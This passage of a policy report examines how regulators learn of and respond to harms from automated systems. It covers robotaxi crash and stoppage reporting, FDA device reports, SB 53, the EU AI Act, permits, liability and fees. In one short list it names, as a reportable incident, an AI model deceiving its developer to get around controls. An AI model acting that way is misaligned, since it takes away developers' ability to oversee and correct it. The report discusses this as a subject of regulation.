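| Federal crash order for automated driving | A crash on a public road | Named companies, 5 days after learning of a serious crash; mid-month for most others | Blocked fire engines, near misses, miles driven |
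| FDA adverse-event database | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one | Manufacturers, usually within 30 days; hospitals, within 10 working days of a death or serious injury | Errors that nobody traces to the device; software that is not legally a device |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Developers of the most advanced models, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Most harm from ordinary use |
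| AI Act, most powerful models | A serious incident | The developer, "without undue delay"; enforceable since August 2026 | Less powerful models |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | A serious incident | The company that built the system, within 2 to 15 days; in practice from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in some products | Uses the Act does not class as high-risk |

### The federal crash order

NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers driverless cars and *Level 2* systems, which steer and brake while a human driver supervises. A company must report within five days of learning that a crash killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag. If a driverless system was on, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes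 after which a vehicle is towed. Companies include less serious driverless crashes in a monthly report. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so an operator does not have to report a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine if there is no collision. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add new kinds of incident because they would burden companies and draw attention away from the crashes most likely to reveal a defect. Six weeks later, the agency wrote to developers about their cars interfering with emergency crews.

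NHTSA had evidently found that pattern without the order, which supports its argument that it also learns from news reports, police reports and complaints. But the letter named no companies or specific incidents (Carrier Management, 2026), so San Francisco's fire department could not tell from it whether NHTSA knew about the department's cases.

The 2025 amendment also dropped the reporting requirement for some minor crashes, such as those in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and does no more than $1,000 of damage. State motor vehicle officials objected in *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) that a car that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a fault in how it detects other vehicles, even if the other driver was to blame. NHTSA replied that it had read thousands of reports and that "fender benders" seldom gave it anything to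 act on.

The order does not require companies to report miles driven either, so the reports cannot show whether a company's cars are becoming safer. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted 681 reported collisions involving automated cars in the city between July 2021 and May 2025. Over roughly the same period, monthly passenger trips grew from about 3,600 to about 400,000, so the collision rate could have fallen even if the number of collisions rose steeply. Waymo stopped publishing its local trip numbers in 2025. NHTSA says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rate safety performance, and that it can request mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for an agency looking for faulty parts, but it does not help California's DMV decide whether a fleet is safe enough to grow.

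NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time, or about $250. At that rate, a wider order would have cost about $10,500 if it covered the 42 incidents that San Francisco logged during its power outage, and about $400,000 if it covered all 1,593 of Waymo's stoppages that day, though software could presumably fill in most of the forms. A rule limited to stoppages that delay an emergency vehicle would be cheap, but Waymo often could not know which ones those were unless the city told it.

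### California's stoppage reports

California has required some of the missing information since 2025. Under the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), robotaxi companies report each *stoppage event*, in which a car stays stopped when it should be moving. They must also give the time and place of each citation, collision and complaint. Previously they sent only totals, which could not show whether incidents clustered around a particular street or hour.

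The rules cover the right harm, but the commission took about 18 months to adopt them. Meanwhile, driverless passenger service grew from about 672,000 miles in the summer of 2023 to more than two million in the spring of 2024. Reports are quarterly, so the commission may not learn of a 1 January stoppage until 1 May. That is soon enough to inform a new rule, but too late if the company is applying to expand in March. Much of the detail is also redacted.

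A shorter reporting deadline is not always better. Until 2025, NHTSA required companies to report the worst crashes within one day. It then extended the deadline to five days because, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, staff often did not follow up for several days and companies usually phoned about the most serious cases anyway.

### The FDA's adverse-event database

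The FDA's system takes reports from more people. Manufacturers and hospitals must report, and doctors and patients can choose to. The public can read most reports online, with names removed.

In 1986, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. A 1990 law required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, but in 2016 the FDA said it had inspected 17 hospitals and found that some had not done so. Hospitals may worry that a report will help a patient sue them, and busy nurses gain nothing from filing one.

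For AI devices, the larger difficulty is that nobody may notice an error. If a program misses a tumour, the patient's chart shows a cancer that doctors found late. Four studies give an idea of what the database misses:

| Study | Reports or devices | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues (2025) | 943 reports on AI devices, 2010–23 | A handful of products accounted for more than 90 percent of them |
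| Handley and colleagues (2024) | 429 reports on AI devices | 25 percent possibly involved the AI; 35 percent had too little information to tell |
| Everhart and colleagues (2025) | About 4.4 million manufacturers' reports on all devices, 2019–22 | 71 percent arrived on time; 9 percent took more than six months |
| Ren and colleagues (2026) | 903 AI devices | About 52 appeared in adverse-event reports |

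The last figure comes from subtracting the devices that Ren and colleagues found in no American report. The absence of reports is poor evidence that a device works, because by the same subtraction, 29 of the 43 devices that companies recalled had no adverse-event report either. Those recalls must have begun with something else, such as the manufacturer's own tests or a customer's complaint. The figure could still mean that most AI devices are harmless.

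Babic and colleagues argue that the database suits devices that break. Each report describes one event with one device, but an AI program can fail by becoming slightly less accurate for one group of patients, which no single case would reveal. The database also doesn't record how often doctors use each device. Michigan's researchers once compared the sepsis model's results with patients' outcomes. A hospital that did this every quarter for a program it uses would learn more than it could by waiting for accidents. The FDA would see the results only if the hospital shared them.

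### Incidents involving advanced models

SB 53, the California law on advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also give the public a way to report them. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- harm from a catastrophe, with the same threshold of deaths, injuries or damage as in the FRONTIER Act
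- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Because this law requires a report only after an injury, some reports will come too late. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell the state until somebody got hurt, although the best time to respond is before then. The EU's code of practice for powerful models, which many leading developers have signed, handles this better by asking for a report of such a theft within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

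Neither the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal nor the false tip in Philadelphia seems to meet California's definition, since nobody was injured and neither developer said its model had deceived it. SB 53 would therefore not have prevented the late notice in either case. The AI Act's broader definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A similar break-in at a French health agency might qualify if it exposed personal data.

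The Act also comes closest to requiring a response. After a report about a high-risk use, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a product off the market. California's emergency office reviews the reports it receives but cannot stop a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report, but the state does not have to act on an accurate report, even of a serious incident.

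It is too early to judge either law by the number of reports it produces. California's first summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 2027. The European duty to report on most high-risk uses has not taken effect, and the Act does not require the AI Office to publish a count of reports about powerful models.

### The company as the only witness

Most of these systems rely mainly on the company that made the product. This is reasonable because the company often knows far more than anyone else, as Waymo did during San Francisco's outage.

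But a company can also fail to notice a harm. Under the federal crash order, the reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars to see how well the system worked, but had not designed that programme to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, which already includes news stories and complaints.

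Automatic monitoring can miss crashes too. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators pointed out that Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications equipment. This gap probably matters less for robotaxis, since a fleet operator will notice when a car doesn't return.

A company may also leave the worst part of an incident out of its report. In its first reports to NHTSA about the pedestrian its car hit in October 2023, Cruise did not mention that the car had dragged her. The agency later fined Cruise $1.5 million for the omission, which it could do because there were other witnesses. NHTSA has also found more innocent errors, in which companies confused driverless systems with Level 2 systems, and it is working with them on corrections.

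Reports from outsiders can reveal harms that the company misses or chooses not to report. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded Waymos illegally passing stopped buses 19 times in the autumn of 2025. No car hit a child, so the crash order did not apply. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after someone filmed a similar case in Atlanta, and it presented the school district's evidence to Waymo. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars that December, but the district recorded more violations afterwards.

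Reports from outsiders also have weaknesses. A city may count a two-minute stop as a blockage, and a taxi union has a reason to send in every complaint it can find. Few patients know which program analyzed their scan. For blocked ambulances, the best arrangement would be for the company to report where each car stood and for how long, the city to report which emergency vehicles were late, and the regulator to match the two by time and place. The CPUC took a small step towards this in 2023, when it asked whether anyone was interested in sharing municipal data with its staff.

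### Confidentiality

Companies have several reasons to keep reports private. Competitors could use a detailed account to learn how a car's software recognises cyclists, or trip data to learn where the most profitable riders live. Passengers may not want strangers to know where and when a car picked them up. A description of how thieves stole a model might help others steal one. Companies may also report more candidly if they do not expect the press to cover each report. American aviation has applied that principle since 1976 through a confidential system, run by NASA, in which pilots and others report their own mistakes.

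These reasons justify hiding some details, but seldom the whole report. NASA removes names and then publishes many of the accounts, so other pilots can learn from them. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the software, whether the car was operating within its design limits, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports objects to letting companies withhold the description, because it explains how a crash on a public road happened. According to the senators' letter, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts such details. Its rivals also have trade secrets, so their openness is good evidence that a company can describe a crash without revealing much confidential information.

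Redactions affect regulators too. NHTSA says federal law prevents it from sharing confidential material even with state governments. California's DMV, which licenses the cars, may therefore see less of a federal crash report than NHTSA, which usually doesn't license them.

Data stay hidden while a confidentiality claim is under review, so a claim can succeed because nobody rules on it. The County Transportation Authority found in 2025 that the CPUC's website listed some robotaxi companies' claims as "under review" more than three years after they were made. If a claim lapsed unless the commission upheld it within, say, 60 days, companies would no longer benefit from delay.

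### Regulators that already knew

The approving body might not act even if every harm were reported to it promptly and in full. In the numerical model earlier, the state agency still approved the fleet when the weight it gave the city's harm doubled from 0.25 to 0.5. Perfect reporting might achieve no more than that doubling. Suppose the weight was 0.25 because the agency heard about only half the harm and counted what it heard at half its value. Full reports would raise the weight only to 0.5, because the agency would still count the harm at half its value.

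The CPUC's vote of August 2023 looks like such a case, because the commissioners had just heard the fire chief describe the blocked engines. The FDA's handling of surgical staplers looks like another, from outside AI. For years the FDA let some manufacturers report familiar problems to a separate database that the public could not see. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had been reported there since 2016, many of them involving staplers. The FDA warned doctors about staplers that same week and soon proposed stricter controls. Its own review counted more than 41,000 stapler reports from 2011 to 2018, including 366 deaths. The agency may already have been preparing its warning, and a report of a death does not prove that the stapler caused it. But the agency had held most of the evidence for years and acted when other people could see it, which is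 a strong argument for making reports public.

Reports have also worked as intended. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents involving Waymos, including crashes into gates and chains, partly because of reports filed under its crash order. A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars, whose software it had already corrected. NHTSA exists to prevent crashes, and this remedy cost little. The blocked streets in 2023 were different, because the CPUC considered them largely outside its job and a remedy would not have been cheap.

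NHTSA's response to blocked ambulances falls somewhere in between. It called developers to meetings and threatened enforcement, and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is working on safety requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. NHTSA also plans to make its crash-reporting order a permanent regulation, which would be a good time to require reports of blocked emergency vehicles too. The senators have asked for those reports, as well as data on miles driven and fleet size.

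An approving body is most likely to respond to a bad report if the consequences are decided in advance. The County Transportation Authority's framework would do this with five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service. A company could move up only after driving a set number of miles and meeting standards for collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of first responders, and the regulator could send it back a stage if its record worsened. The regulator would keep some discretion, since a company's performance during a citywide power cut is poor evidence of its performance in an ordinary week. The scheme would give companies a new reason to underreport obstructions, so the state would need the city's dispatch records to check their figures.

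## Giving those harmed the power to stop, condition or charge

The power to stop the cars for a few hours, attach conditions to their permit, or make the company pay for the harm gives a city more influence than reports alone. The table shows how far each instrument opens the four routes.

| Instrument | Information | Money | Political pressure | Legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency zones | A breach shows the state which company ignored an order | None | Little | Little |
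| Police notices | The state learns of a traffic violation within days | No fine | Some, if the public sees the totals | Evidence for a later case |
| Staged permits | The company must report its failure rates | Slower growth costs the company revenue | Anyone can see a failed standard | A written standard to cite |
| Liability | Lawsuits can uncover internal documents | The company pays the victim | Some, through publicity | Against the company, seldom the approving body |
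| Insurance and bonds | Insurers learn about risks, mostly in private | Premiums or a deposit | Little | A successful claimant gets paid |
| Fees | Each bill records an incident | The company pays the city | Little | The company can contest the bill |
| Payments to host communities | Little | The company pays residents | Strong, if residents can withhold consent | Residents can enforce the contract |

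In every row the company pays, not the approving body, so these instruments work mainly by changing what the company does with its approval.

### Emergency zones and police notices

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave cities a limited power to stop robotaxis, and the DMV wrote the detailed rules in April 2026. Local emergency officials can send companies an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars during an incident, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company has two minutes to direct its cars out. It must also answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to take manual control of a car.

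A 30-second answer would have helped in San Francisco's power outage, when one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo. The two-minute rule might have helped less, because it now requires the company to "issue direction to its fleet," which does not move a car that has stalled or run out of battery. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed its draft after commenters objected that it went beyond AB 1777. Firefighters can already scan a code on a Waymo to report that it is in their way, but Mariano Elias of the fire department told ABC7 San Francisco that this works only some of the time.

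Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has also been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the incident as a possible danger to others. The notice carries no fine, although Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* likened the consequences to those for human drivers. The notice's effect depends on how the DMV responds. Under the April rules, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, location or speed without suspending the whole permit.

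The notices inform the licensing agency of harm on a city street much faster than a quarterly report would. But a fire captain whose engine is stuck behind a robotaxi generally cannot issue one and has to find a police officer. The company is also the one that delivers the notice to the DMV. It can lose its permit for failing to do so, but the department would probably need police records to discover that a notice was missing.

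The first big test came on 4 July, three days after the notices began, when more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and some ran out of power. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the manual overrides "did not work as designed," as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) recounts. He asked for proof that the cars can cope with large incidents and for overrides that work, without which a firefighter's right to take control of a car is of little use.

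In October, the city kept Waymo and Zoox out of the Presidio and large parts of the Marina and the Embarcadero during Fleet Week, a naval celebration that draws crowds to the waterfront. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that the city had never done this for Fleet Week, though it commonly does so for other large events. The practice seems to predate the emergency power, so the city probably relied on the companies' cooperation. The city also added public transport and discouraged people from driving, so even if the weekend went smoothly, it would be hard to tell how much keeping robotaxis away helped.

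The California DMV's November order barring Waymo from freeways is the clearest use of a targeted limit. Waymo then restricted its freeway driving in other markets too, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). One state's order can evidently protect people in other states, but no city could have issued this one.

### Permits that depend on performance

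An emergency zone lasts only as long as the emergency. A five-stage framework from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority would set longer-lasting conditions by tying each expansion to a company's record. The authority's board approved the framework as a concept in 2025, but the state has not adopted it, and the authority cannot issue permits.

The framework's fleet limits depend on population, and the table gives them for a city of San Francisco's size:

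| Stage | Largest fleet | Where and when | Miles needed to enter | Most first-responder obstructions to enter, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 340 | Almost anywhere, at any hour | None | Not applicable |
| Driverless pilot, no fares | 170 | Mainly residential areas, evenings, up to 25 mph | 2 million with a driver | 7,000 |
| Commercial service 1 | 340 | As in the pilot | 1 million driverless | 3,000 |
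| Commercial service 2 | 1,700 | Outside the urban core, midday and evenings, up to 35 mph | 2 million driverless | 400 |
| Commercial service 3 | 3,400 | Almost anywhere, at any hour | 5 million driverless | 200 |

A company would also have to keep its rates of collisions, injuries and deaths below the national rates for human drivers, which the authority used as placeholders until local rates are available. The limits on unplanned stops and on cars that staff have to fetch become stricter at each stage, as the fleet grows and reaches busier streets.

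Companies do not publish enough data to test the scheme on a real fleet, so the authority simulated an operator called Omicron. After almost two years of testing with drivers, Omicron began its driverless pilot and had a minor collision in the second month. It had driven so little that this one collision put its rate at 324 per 100 million miles, far above the limit of 132. The regulator placed it on provisional status, which required its rate to fall every quarter. More miles without a collision brought the rate below the limit six months later.

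Omicron later spent more than two years in the second commercial stage. It could have left 18 months earlier, but its cars stopped in traffic too often, a harm that California's permits have mostly ignored. The limit was 12,500 stops of more than two minutes per 100 million miles, and Omicron stayed in the stage until its rate fell from about 15,500 to 12,300. The scheme allows the regulator to return an operator to an earlier stage, but Omicron never did badly enough for that. Because the authority chose the failure rates, the simulation shows how the rules would work but is not evidence that they would prevent harm.

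The collision standard is weak at first because collisions are rare. A company whose true rate was twice the limit would expect 2.64 collisions in its first million driverless miles. It would pass if it had no more than one, and the chance of that is about 26 percent. At five million miles, its chance of passing falls to about 2 percent. Even at that distance, deaths are too rare to test a company's death rate. Stops are much more common, so a regulator can measure them well with a small fleet. The authority accepts that its scheme limits the public's exposure to risk and does not prove that a company is safe.

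One bad day can also distort the figures. The limit for the final stage allows one long stop per 8,000 miles. If all of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages in the December outage counted as unplanned stops, they would use up the allowance for 12.7 million miles, which is more than three months of driving if each of the 829 cars covers 150 miles a day. The regulator could use its discretion to allow for such a day, if it justified and documented the decision, but an agency that cares little about blocked streets could use the same discretion to excuse blockages.

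The DMV's April rules contain a much weaker version. Before applying for deployment, a company must test for 50,000 miles with a driver and then another 50,000 without one. An average human driver would have less than a 7 percent chance of a property-damage collision in 50,000 miles, so a clean record proves very little. The DMV also requires a structured argument that the cars are safe, and it now collects data on miles driven and immobilized cars. With those data and its power to limit fleets, the department could apply much of San Francisco's proposal.

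### When a lawsuit can replace a permit

Liability leaves the company free to choose its precautions and makes it pay if someone gets hurt. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared this with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when a company knows more than the regulator about its risks and how to reduce them, as Waymo does. It also costs less to administer, because courts handle only cases in which harm occurs.

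Shavell identified two main weaknesses of liability. A company has too little reason to prevent a harm larger than it could pay for, since bankruptcy limits its loss. An AI model that helped someone start a pandemic would be an extreme case. A company may also escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. If 50 people were waiting for the transit vehicle that ran 41 minutes late during San Francisco's outage, and valued their time at $20 an hour, they lost about $680 in total but only about $14 each, too little for a lawsuit to be worthwhile. A patient whose ambulance was late may have lost far more but be unable to prove it.

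Public prosecutors can partly fill this gap, as the state attorneys general are trying to do in their suits against OpenAI. A city has more trouble suing for its own costs. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to let an Arizona city recover the cost of an evacuation after a train carrying dangerous gas derailed. Courts in many states take the same approach and leave it to legislatures to decide when a company must pay for public services. San Francisco would therefore have a stronger case under a law that provides for a charge than in an ordinary suit to recover the cost of its dispatchers' time.

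Shavell recommended using liability and regulation together, since each covers some of the other's failures. That is a good argument against letting a permit block lawsuits, as it does for some medical devices under *Riegel*.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over software. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, which the 1985 law it replaces left unclear. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

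A patient could find it nearly impossible to prove that an AI system is defective, so the directive also changes the rules of evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can be liable for a fault that an update introduces, which matters for medical software that changes after clearance.

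The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so a European city could not use it to recover the cost of a delayed fire engine. Discrimination alone does not qualify, so most job applicants rejected by faulty software cannot claim. Older products remain under the old law, and no one will know for years how generously courts apply the presumptions.

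### Insurance and bonds

A right to damages is useless if the company cannot pay. California requires companies that test or deploy driverless cars to show they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. That is enough for many single crashes, but it would cover only a small share of the damages from a catastrophe that killed 50 people.

Insurance can also prevent harm if the insurer charges careless companies more. Yin, Kunreuther and White found good evidence of this in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), a study of underground fuel tanks. When Michigan ended a state fund that paid for cleaning up leaks, tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old tanks likely to leak. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent because owners closed or replaced such tanks. Insurers could price that risk because they knew which tanks leaked,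 but they have little experience with AI models and none with an AI catastrophe.

An insurer also covers only the claims its customer might have to pay. If nobody can sue over a blocked fire engine, the risk of blocking one does not affect the premium, and insurance adds nothing to the underlying liability rules.

A bond can cover such harms, because the approving body decides what triggers payment. The company deposits money, or pays a third party to guarantee it, and forfeits some of the money if it breaks a condition of its permit. This is most useful with companies that might go out of business. When the breast implant maker PIP went bankrupt, its victims had to seek compensation from the certifier instead. But if the approving body also decides whether a company has broken a condition, payment depends on the same body that may have given the harm too little weight.

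### Fines that companies treat as a cost

San Francisco already fines Waymo for illegal parking. The company received 8,309 tickets, worth $957,008, between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, compared with 589 in all of 2024 (Herger (2026), *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). The fleet also grew, so the increase alone does not show that fines have no effect. The 577 tickets its cars received at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf are stronger evidence (the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), *Waymo无人车18个月在旧金山吃了8300多张违停罚单 同一个路口被贴577次条*). In Austin, the same tow-away violation came up 64 times (Popa (2026), *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*).

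The safety researcher Philip Koopman thinks the fines are too small to change Waymo's behaviour. They came to about $1,700 a day, and the company now has more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area. If parking officers catch one illegal stop in 50, the average ticket of $115 works out to $2.30 per stop, which may be less than a passenger would pay for the convenience.

### A fee for blocked emergency responses

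Connie Chan has proposed a fee for impeding emergency crews and for false emergency reports. It has a precedent in a California law that lets public agencies bill drunk drivers up to $12,000 for the emergency response to an accident they cause. But Chan's fee would recover only the city's costs, which are probably a small part of the harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet blocks 100 emergency responses a year. Each blocked response costs the city $1,000 in staff time, and one in 500 also causes a death. If we value a life at $12 million, roughly as American regulators do, the expected harm is $1,000 + $12,000,000/500 = $25,000 per blocked response, or $2.5 million a year.

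The operator has four options. It can do nothing, keep a team ready to fetch stalled cars, also improve its software and avoid the streets around fire stations, or do all this and run fewer cars at busy hours. The last three columns give its total cost for the year, including the fee:

| Option | Cost of precautions | Blocked responses | No fee | $1,000 fee | $25,000 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
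| Do nothing | $0 | 100 | **$0** | **$0.10m** | $2.50m |
| Retrieval team | $0.6m | 60 | $0.6m | $0.66m | $2.10m |
| Team, software and routes | $1.2m | 30 | $1.2m | $1.23m | **$1.95m** |
| All this and fewer cars | $4.0m | 20 | $4.0m | $4.02m | $4.50m |

With no fee, or a fee that covers only the city's costs, the operator does nothing. With the full fee, it chooses the third option, and blocked responses fall by 70 percent. The third option is also the best for everyone combined, because the last option would cost another $2.8 million to prevent $250,000 of harm. If the fleet carries five million passengers a year, the precautions and the fee together cost 39 cents a ride.

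The city would not need an exact estimate of the harm, because any fee between $20,000 and $280,000 makes the third option cheapest. A fee near the top of that range could drive the operator out of the city. A fee below $15,000 would not change which option the operator chooses.

Detection matters more, because if the city can prove only half the cases, a $25,000 fee costs the operator an average of $12,500 per blocked response, and doing nothing is again the cheapest option. The city would have to charge $50,000 for each proven case to restore the $25,000 average. That could be legally difficult, because California's constitution treats most local charges above the government's reasonable costs as taxes, which need voters' approval. Penalties for breaking the law are an exception, so the state could make it a violation to block an emergency vehicle and set the penalty.

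A fee of the right size makes the approving body's bias matter less. In the earlier fleet-size example, a state agency that counted only a quarter of the harm allowed 900 cars when 500 would have been best. If the operator had to pay for the harm and could collect the full benefit in fares, it would stop at 500 even with a permit for 900. The patient still needs compensation, which a fee paid to the city does not provide. If the patient also wins damages, the operator should be able to deduct them from the fee, or it will pay for the same harm twice.

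### Paying a community in advance

A company that offers a community money for its consent may make people less willing to give it. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) describes a survey in a Swiss community that was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository. About 51 percent of residents said they would accept the repository. When the interviewers added that the government would pay each resident several thousand dollars a year, support fell to 25 percent. The researchers concluded that payment weakened people's sense of civic duty.

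A data centre is a commercial project, so its neighbours are less likely to see hosting it as a duty in the first place. Still, a developer might do better to offer them lower electricity bills or quieter cooling, which address their complaints directly, than to send cheques.

### Local abuse, small firms and fragmented rules

Cities could misuse these powers, for instance to protect taxi drivers. San Diego's council voted unanimously in September to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Even a temporary ban harms people who rely on the cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told ABC7 San Francisco that a janitor has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital.

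AB 1777 guards against this fairly well, because a zone requires an emergency and ends when the emergency does. The state could also publish a list of every zone, so that a city that claimed emergencies very often would have to justify them. Fees create a different temptation, because a city that keeps the money gains from each incident it records. A company should therefore be able to use its own video to contest a bill before someone the city does not employ.

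The burden on small companies depends on the type of requirement. A fee per incident grows with the harm, so a company with ten cars and few incidents pays almost nothing. A telephone line answered within 30 seconds, day and night, costs about the same for ten cars as for a thousand. San Francisco's proposal would also require two million miles with a safety driver. At an average of 15 miles an hour and a wage of $30 an hour, that would cost $4 million, compared with $100,000 for the DMV's 50,000 miles. A company that can afford to develop a robotaxi can probably afford $4 million, but the delay may hurt it more than the expense.

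Some small companies may have to leave the market, which is not always a loss. Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds. About 6 percent of producers, mostly small ones, left immediately, and they were more likely than the rest to have poor environmental records. Pollution problems then fell. The rule removed companies that had survived partly because they could go bankrupt and leave others with the damage.

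These powers need not create different rules in each place. AB 1777 sets one procedure for the whole state and lets local officials decide when to use it. A fee could work the same way, using a statewide formula and local evidence about which ambulances were late. Waymo would then need only one billing system for all 18 counties, and it would pay most where its cars delayed ambulances most often.
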